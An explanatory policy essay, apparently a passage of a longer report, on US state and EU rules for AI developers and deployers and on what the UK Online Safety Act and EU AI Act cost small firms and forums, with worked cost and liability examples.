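California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York will require similar frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers. These developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028.

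All three laws place their duties on large model providers, which is almost the reverse of setting a weak floor on deployers. They don't quite set a floor on providers either, because a developer writes its own framework, and publishing it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. The audits in Illinois could make the promises in these frameworks more reliable.

These laws deal mainly with catastrophes, which Tsoy's model leaves out, so its finding that deployers do less safety work when the provider does more is no reason to doubt them. A tutoring app, for example, has no programme to prevent biological attacks, so it has nothing of that kind to cut back. The provider can still pass on some of the cost through its fees, but a framework costs about the same to write however many customers the provider has, so the increase for each deployer should be small.

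### Colorado's change of course

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it with a narrower one before enforcing it. The 2024 law required both developers and users of high-risk systems to take care to prevent discrimination. It also required risk management and impact assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Companies objected that it was too burdensome, and x.AI sued to block it. The attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being, so there is no evidence of what effect duties on both developers and users would have had.

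The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although x.AI could still ask the court to delay it. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. However, large parts of health care and insurance are exempt because other laws cover them.

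The firm that sells the ranking tool must describe the tool's intended uses, known risks and training data to employers, give them instructions for monitoring it, and tell them about important updates. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can then correct false information and ask for a review by a trained person with the power to change the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable".

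A company that trains a general-purpose model can often avoid these duties. The law doesn't cover a chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids using its output for them. The usage policy therefore partly determines who has the duties, as it does under Article 25 in Europe. A company also doesn't count as a developer if its component is used in a ranking tool without the company's knowledge.

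Human review is probably the most expensive of these duties, and it falls on the employer. But it is a weak substitute for a more accurate tool. If the tool wrongly rejects 100 applicants and 10 of them ask for a review, even a perfect reviewer would leave the other 90 rejected. The law sets no maximum error rate for either firm, so a developer that tests less can't rely on the employer to make up the difference, unlike the provider in the model by Laufer and colleagues. But it can still leave the employer to pay for more reviews. The employer can limit that cost by buying a better tool, and the documents the developer must supply may help it choose one.

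### Liability and contracts

Contracts already leave most of the cost of accidents with deployers. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* generally limit what the provider owes a customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Both companies promise to defend customers against claims that the service infringes copyright or other intellectual property. In return, customers must indemnify the provider, meaning cover its losses, for some claims that arise from their own data or use of the service.

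Suppose the software firm pays a model provider $60,000 a year, and a bias in the model leads to a $2 million settlement with rejected applicants. Under a limit of this kind, the firm could recover at most $60,000, or 3% of the settlement. It would bear the other 97% itself, even if it could not have found the bias. This fits the main version of Tsoy's model, in which only the deployers bear the cost of accidents.

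Colorado has restricted such terms for automated decisions that break the state's discrimination laws. The court divides liability between the developer and the firm that used the tool according to their relative fault, and a contract can't make either firm cover the other's share. The developer isn't liable for uses that it neither intended nor advertised, and both firms may still buy insurance.

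If the firms can renegotiate their fees, the ban on indemnities may make little difference to safety, since the developer can raise its price to cover the damages it expects to pay. The ban matters more when one of the firms can't pay the damages. An indemnity from a firm with $200,000 in assets is worth little against a $2 million claim, so a large developer that relied on one was carrying more risk than it would seem from the contract.

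Victims can still go partly unpaid when the court divides the fault between firms. Suppose rejected applicants win $1 million, and the court puts 70% of the fault on a small employer that has only $200,000 and 30% on the developer. The applicants collect $500,000. They could get the rest from the developer only if existing law makes each firm liable for the whole sum, because the new act doesn't create such a rule.

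Liability also gives a provider a reason to set its own minimum safety standard for deployers. In Tsoy's model, a provider that is liable for accidents bargains with each deployer over the deployer's safety work as well as the fee. A provider could, for example, require human review of every rejection and cut off customers that skip it. It has less to gain from using such a term to avoid its own share of the safety work, because it now pays for some of the resulting accidents.

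### The closest match to a weak floor on deployers

Once the EU's high-risk duties apply to tools such as the applicant ranker in December 2027, they will probably be the closest of these laws to the rule that backfires in the model by Laufer and colleagues, though none matches it exactly. The software firm will have to show that its tool is accurate enough and that it has managed the risks. If the underlying model isn't powerful enough to pose systemic risk, the company that trained it will mostly have to provide documents, and few even of those if the model is open-source.

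Powerful models are only a partial exception. Their providers must reduce risks as well as document them, but the Act means risks on the scale of a major accident or a large cyberattack, which would not normally include unfair rankings of job applicants. The Act therefore sets minimum requirements for both model providers and software firms, but for different harms, and the duty to reduce the risk of unfair rankings falls almost entirely on the software firm.

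Whether the EU's minimum requirement is weak depends on standards that were unfinished when the EU postponed the duties. If those standards require more than good firms already do, the tools can't become less safe, although model providers may leave software firms to do most of the extra work. If they require slightly less, a provider whose fees are fixed in advance could cut its own work on bias and rely on its customers to meet the standard. Standards bodies can reduce this risk by measuring what current tools achieve before they choose a minimum. Repeating the measurements after December 2027 would also help show whether Tsoy or Laufer and colleagues have the better model.

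## What compliance costs small firms

The software firm that sells the applicant-ranking tool may have ten employees, but much of the cost of complying with a safety rule would be about the same if it had ten thousand. Suppose legal advice, a risk assessment and record-keeping cost $40,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm that takes in $400,000, and 0.01% for one that takes in $400 million. If both firms previously kept a tenth of their revenue as profit, the small one loses all its profit and the large one loses a thousandth of its profit.

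Some compliance costs grow with the firm. A platform with a hundred times as many posts to check may need nearly a hundred times as many moderators, so moderation can take a similar share of revenue at small and large platforms. Small firms are at a clearer disadvantage in reading and interpreting the rules and documenting their compliance.

The UK's Online Safety Act covers most services where users can see each other's posts, as well as search engines and pornography sites. The government estimated that 80% of the 25,000 British providers it covers were micro-businesses, with fewer than ten employees (Smith, 2026, *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*). Volunteers who run a forum have to comply too. Iptegrity's *2 billion cost to British businesses for Online Safety Bill* puts the number of high-risk businesses under the original bill at 720, less than 3% of the total.

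### What firms told the regulator

Ofcom's *Online Safety Business Survey* (2026) asked staff responsible for online safety at 125 services what they thought of the Online Safety Act and what it had cost them. Researchers also held ten longer interviews. The work ran from February to April 2026 and covered four sizes of firm, from under 10 employees to 250 or more.

The sample is not representative, as Ofcom warns. The researchers set a minimum number of firms for each size, so large firms make up a much bigger share of the survey than of the services the Act covers. Firms that had done little to comply may also have been less willing to take part.

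In Ofcom's business survey, 58% of respondents agreed that the Act was expensive to implement, and 46% found its requirements difficult to understand. The *Online safety business survey questionnaire* put these statements to everyone, including the one in eight who hadn't clearly heard of the Act before, so the 58% partly reflects the law's reputation.

A question put only to the services that had made changes (44%, or about 55) is a better guide to experience. They rated the staff time spent understanding the rules, the staff time spent changing the service, and the money spent on those changes. For each, about a third called the cost high or very high, and between 20% and 29% called it low or very low. "Very high" meant that the cost threatened the organisation's survival, but Ofcom's summary combines those answers with "high".

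The summary doesn't break the ratings down by firm size either. Costs were highest at pornography services and at services whose users had come across illegal or harmful content, so costs depend on a firm's risks as well as its size. Micro-businesses were among the groups with less favourable views of the Act, while firms with 250 or more employees were particularly positive. Services that had not yet made changes most often blamed a lack of money and staff, though only 27 answered that question.

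One business told interviewers that it had spent $30,000–50,000 connecting its service to outside tools and was paying another $5,000–10,000 a month to use them. That comes to $90,000–170,000 in the first year. Even the low end is more than a fifth of revenue for a firm that takes in $400,000 a year. Another business moved its user forum to Facebook because it couldn't afford the extra moderation.

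### Forums that closed and came back

In December 2024 the operator of London Fixed Gear and Single Speed (LFGSS), a cycling forum, announced that it would close before the Act's first duties took effect in March 2025. About 300 other forums on the same system, with 275,000 monthly users between them, would also close. The operator's post, reproduced in the Hacker News discussion *Lfgss shutting down 16th March 2025*, is mostly about personal liability. Over 28 years, people whose posts the operator had moderated had responded with death threats and false copyright claims. The operator expected such people to use the Act to retaliate, and thought that paying lawyers would not remove the risk.

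The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Linklaters' *The first (proper) year of the UK’s Online Safety Act #1*, so a forum with no revenue could be fined up to £18 million. The fines in 2025 were far smaller and went to services, including the message board 4chan, that had ignored Ofcom or failed to check users' ages. But the operator had to decide before seeing how Ofcom would use its powers.

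The operator also believed that the Act required forums to scan images for child sexual abuse, which another participant in the discussion disputed. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* describes detection of such images as one of the strong measures that apply to high-risk services even when they are small. An ordinary cycling forum probably would not have had to do it. Misunderstandings like this are part of the burden of complicated rules, because a volunteer who can't afford advice has to guess what the rules require.

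LFGSS later came back online. The Hamster Forum, for owners of pet hamsters, closed in March 2025 and reopened two months later. In *UK Online Safety Regulations and impact on Forums*, a discussion among people who run forums, the Hamster Forum's operator describes deleting all 850 members' accounts and restarting with 45 former members. About a year after the closure, the forum had 622 members. The operator had switched off private messages and installed an AI moderation tool, which sometimes misclassified talk of keeping "him" or "her" in a cage as child cruelty. The same person also closed a second forum, which has stayed shut, and its members moved to the chat service Discord.

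GamingOnLinux, a computer games site, closed its forum in 2024 and reopened it in January 2026. In *Welcome back to the GamingOnLinux Forum*, Dawe (2026) recalls facing hundreds of pages of rules and getting little help from Ofcom on what they covered.

Other sites stayed open but offered less. Archive Team's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a list kept by volunteers who preserve websites, includes a forum for a programming language that turned off private messages and several communities that announced plans to block British users. A service in another country can avoid the Act's costs by blocking British users, who then lose access.

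Some forums would have closed anyway. BikeRadar shut its cycling forum on the day the duties took effect, but it blamed rising operating costs and said that online communities had changed since 2007.

Gilbert (2025), in *Should the government repeal the Online Safety Act?*, reports that the technology lawyer Neil Brown had counted 22 closures. That is fewer than one in a thousand of the British providers covered by the Act. The count can't include forums that people decided not to start, and a forum that reopens with half its members is no longer counted.

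### How slight the costs are

Ofcom expects the cost for small sites to be negligible or, at most, in the low thousands of pounds. It says a service with good reason to consider itself low-risk needs only clear terms, a way for users to complain, the ability to remove illegal posts quickly and a named person responsible for compliance. Ofcom doesn't intend to penalise small services that try to comply in good faith.

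The government's figures support this for the average small firm. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's estimates of what laws cost business, reviewed them in RPC (2024). The Act's estimated direct cost to business was about £263 million a year, of which large and medium-sized firms would bear around 94%. The remaining £16 million or so, divided among at least 20,000 small and micro-businesses, comes to less than £800 each. A few risky services could still face much higher costs than this average, and the committee wanted the government to explain why its estimates for the smallest firms had risen sharply.

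Gilbert went through Ofcom's process as a forum operator would and found the web pages confusing. The risk assessment guidance had 84 pages, and the form for recording the result had 33. Even an operator who expects to find nothing has to consider 17 categories of illegal content, including terrorism and the proceeds of crime. If this takes 30 hours at £20 an hour, it costs £600, well within Ofcom's range. But a volunteer who earns nothing from the forum may prefer to give it up.

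Shorter guidance wouldn't necessarily help. Smith points out that the Act requires Ofcom's codes to be clear and detailed enough for providers to know what to do. A vague two-page code would be quicker to read, but a cautious operator would need a lawyer to interpret it.

Gilbert concludes that critics have exaggerated the burden, partly because Ofcom is very unlikely to act against a harmless forum. This should reassure an operator who has tried to comply and made a mistake. But it is a poor defence of the paperwork, because a rarely enforced rule burdens careful operators more than careless ones.

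### What the AI Act's estimates include

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a supplier would spend about €6,000–7,000 to make an average high-risk AI system, worth about €170,000, comply with the rules. Checking that the system complied could add €3,000–7,500. The Commission expected a business using the system to spend €5,000–8,000 a year on human oversight.

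These figures draw on a study for the Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, and two consultancies. The study estimated the cost of each requirement for a firm that was doing none of the work already:

| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Check the training data | €2,763 |
| Keep documents and records | €4,390 |
| Give users information | €3,627 |
| Provide human oversight | €7,764 |
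| Make the system accurate and robust | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of the value of the average system. The Commission reaches a lower figure by excluding work that suppliers would do anyway, such as testing accuracy, and by counting human oversight separately as a cost to users.

Both figures leave out the largest fixed cost, the quality management system that suppliers of high-risk systems also need. This is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting their products. The study put the cost of creating one from scratch at €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. Spread over 50 high-risk products, maintenance would cost €1,428 a year per product, but a start-up with one product would pay the full €71,400.

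This explains why published figures differ so much. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, warned that the Act could cost a small firm up to €400,000, roughly the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance. The figure is possible for a firm that has no such system, but many makers of medical devices and industrial products already have one because other laws or their customers require it. For a young software firm, €400,000 may be closer to the actual cost than €7,000. All these estimates are forecasts made before the final text of the Act and the spread of large language models, and nobody has yet been able to compare them with what firms have actually spent.

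The Act gives small firms some relief. They can use a simplified form for technical documents and get free priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under a regulator's supervision. For most firms the maximum fine is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, but for small and medium-sized firms it is the lower. The smallest firms can also meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simpler way.

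The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments extended the simpler quality management rules to all small and medium-sized firms. It also offered simplified documents and more lenient fines to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover. These concessions help most with costs that don't depend on how many products a firm sells.

The 16-month postponement of the high-risk duties, to December 2027, also saves money. A quality management system costs €71,400 a year to maintain, so a firm that would not otherwise have one saves about €95,000. The delay also gives small firms a chance to see the technical standards before they pay for advice on meeting them. It doesn't reduce their annual costs once the duties apply.

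### What happened after the EU's data protection law

There is better evidence on a comparable law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. It requires firms of all sizes to have a legal basis for using personal data, to keep it secure and, in many cases, to document what they do with it.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained market share.

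The overall effect was gone by the end of 2018, although it lasted longer in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. Websites may have dropped unfamiliar suppliers as a precaution and taken them back when no large fines followed. LFGSS and the Hamster Forum went through a similar cycle.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found larger and more lasting losses. They examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. The law led about a third of available apps to leave, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The drop in new apps matters because nobody can tell in advance which ones will become popular. Using an economic model, they estimated that the law would reduce the value users got from apps by about a third in the long run. The estimate leaves out what users gained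 in privacy.

The GDPR also restricts how firms can earn money from personal data, so paperwork doesn't explain all of these losses. Suppliers of high-risk AI also have fixed compliance costs, but the AI Act doesn't restrict how they earn money in the same way. The two studies therefore show what kind of effect to look for, but not how large it will be for AI.

### Whether moderation duties entrench large platforms

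The operator of LFGSS thought that only big technology companies would be able to comply with the Online Safety Act, and that the Act would concentrate more of the internet on their platforms. Techdirt's *Death Of A Forum* makes the same argument. The campaigners in Open Rights Group's *Free expression online* add that the Act pushes people out of safe communities and into Facebook, where many of the problems are.

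Two of the cases above fit this account closely. One business moved its forum to Facebook, and the hamster enthusiast's second forum ended up on Discord. In such cases, the large platform gains members without doing anything to attract them. It can also spread the cost of reading a new rule over millions of users.

Large and medium-sized firms, though, bear nearly all of the Act's estimated costs, and Ofcom asks the most of services that are large or risky. A rule can even help small firms compete if it costs large platforms more per user. Few forums have closed permanently, and Gilbert expects the problems to fade as operators see whom Ofcom pursues.

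Both accounts can be right, because they describe different firms. An existing low-risk forum can usually afford the basic measures, so the Act is unlikely to force most of them to close. A small service with real risks needs some of the same detection tools as a large platform but has fewer users over which to spread the cost. Age checks can also drive its customers away. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* found that the direct costs were not prohibitive, but that many pornography services had lost visitors and therefore advertising revenue.

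The evidence from apps suggests looking at new services rather than closures. A supplier of forum software could test whether the Act discourages people from starting forums by comparing how many opened each month, before and after March 2025, in Britain and in countries without such a law. A similar test for AI could compare the number of new hiring tools in Europe and elsewhere before and after December 2027.

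### Exempting small firms

Open Rights Group wants the government to exempt small, harmless sites. This would save money for most providers under the Act while removing only about 6% of its cost to business. The EU's Digital Services Act already exempts platforms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover from many of its duties, unless they have a very large number of users.

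It is hard to tell which small sites are harmless. Gilbert notes that Britain deliberately left out a size threshold because it wanted the law to cover small forums about suicide and self-harm. During the debates on the bill, the Labour MP Alex Davies-Jones argued that sorting services by size would miss some of the most extreme harms, according to *Categorisation of services in the Online Safety Act*. Ofcom's chief executive likewise says in *Letter from Dame Melanie Dawes to the Secretary of State* (2024) that high-risk services should take greater precautions even when they are small.

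An exemption can also change where harm occurs. In its response to Ofcom's consultation, the University of East Anglia's Centre for Competition Policy (CCP) pointed out that harm moves back and forth between services with more and less reach. The RPC warned that harmful content might migrate to small platforms with few resources or no intention of complying. Image Intercept's free checks have already found known child abuse material on small sites. Gaps in detecting it remain, particularly among smaller providers, according to techUK's *Ofcom publishes first post OSA assessment of the tech sector*.

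Exempting small services could cost more than it saves if offenders moved to even a few of them. Exempting 20,000 services that each spend £800 a year would save £16 million a year. If 20 of them, or one in a thousand, attracted offenders and each caused £1 million of extra harm a year, the exemption would cost society £4 million a year more than it saved. Without the exemption, though, the other 19,980 operators would have good reason to resent paying for a problem they didn't cause.

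Thresholds also give firms a reason to stay or appear small. A participant in the LFGSS discussion cited a British tax discount of £4,000 for small employers, which led some businesses to divide their workers among thousands of tiny companies. Counting employees works especially badly for AI, since a tiny firm can run a widely used application. The number of users, or of decisions a tool influences, would better measure the harm it could do.

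### Cheaper ways to comply

Ofcom responds by varying the duties according to risk and size, and after consultation it dropped some measures for small, low-risk services. But a service has to assess its risks before it can show that they are low, so even low-risk services bear the fixed cost of an assessment. A regulator could reduce that cost by publishing completed assessments for common types of service. A hobby forum would then need to record only how it differed from the example. Gilbert found that a book forum, Rambling Readers, had already put its assessment online, where similar forums can read it at no extra cost.

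A service that follows all the relevant measures in Ofcom's codes counts as complying with the duties they cover, so a small firm doesn't have to design and defend its own measures. Some charities and companies told Ofcom that firms might do no more than the codes require, or even drop protections they already have. A weak minimum safety standard creates the same risk. The risk is greater at a large platform with many protections to drop than at a forum with one moderator.

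Free tools such as ROOST's reduce the cost of detection and review. They do less to reduce the time spent working out what the law requires. Firms in Ofcom's survey rated that work about as burdensome as making the changes. Someone also has to correct the tools' mistakes, such as reporting a hamster cage.

The CCP suggests letting small platforms free ride on what large ones learn from moderation, for example by telling them which users the large platforms have repeatedly blocked. This does little harm, since the large platforms have already done the work for their own reasons. The lists would also help small sites recognise some of the blocked users who move to them. They would need safeguards, since one platform's mistake could shut an innocent person out of many.

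Small firms can also reuse documents from their software supplier, but these cover only part of the work. In *Online Safety Act (New OfCom Rules)*, a discussion started by SeanDrownedinSound, forum operators asked what the forum software company Discourse would do for them. They were told that Discourse provides tools, such as a button for reporting illegal content, but that each community's administrators remain responsible for complying.

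An AI deployer is in much the same position. If good documentation from the model provider halved what a software firm spent on keeping records and informing users, the firm would save about €4,000 of its €29,277 in compliance costs, by the estimates in the Commission's study. The two largest items, accuracy and human oversight, would still cost €18,497, because they depend on what the product does and who uses it. If the firm bought a finished ranking tool from a larger supplier instead of building one, it would avoid most of that cost, but employers would have one fewer independent product to choose from.
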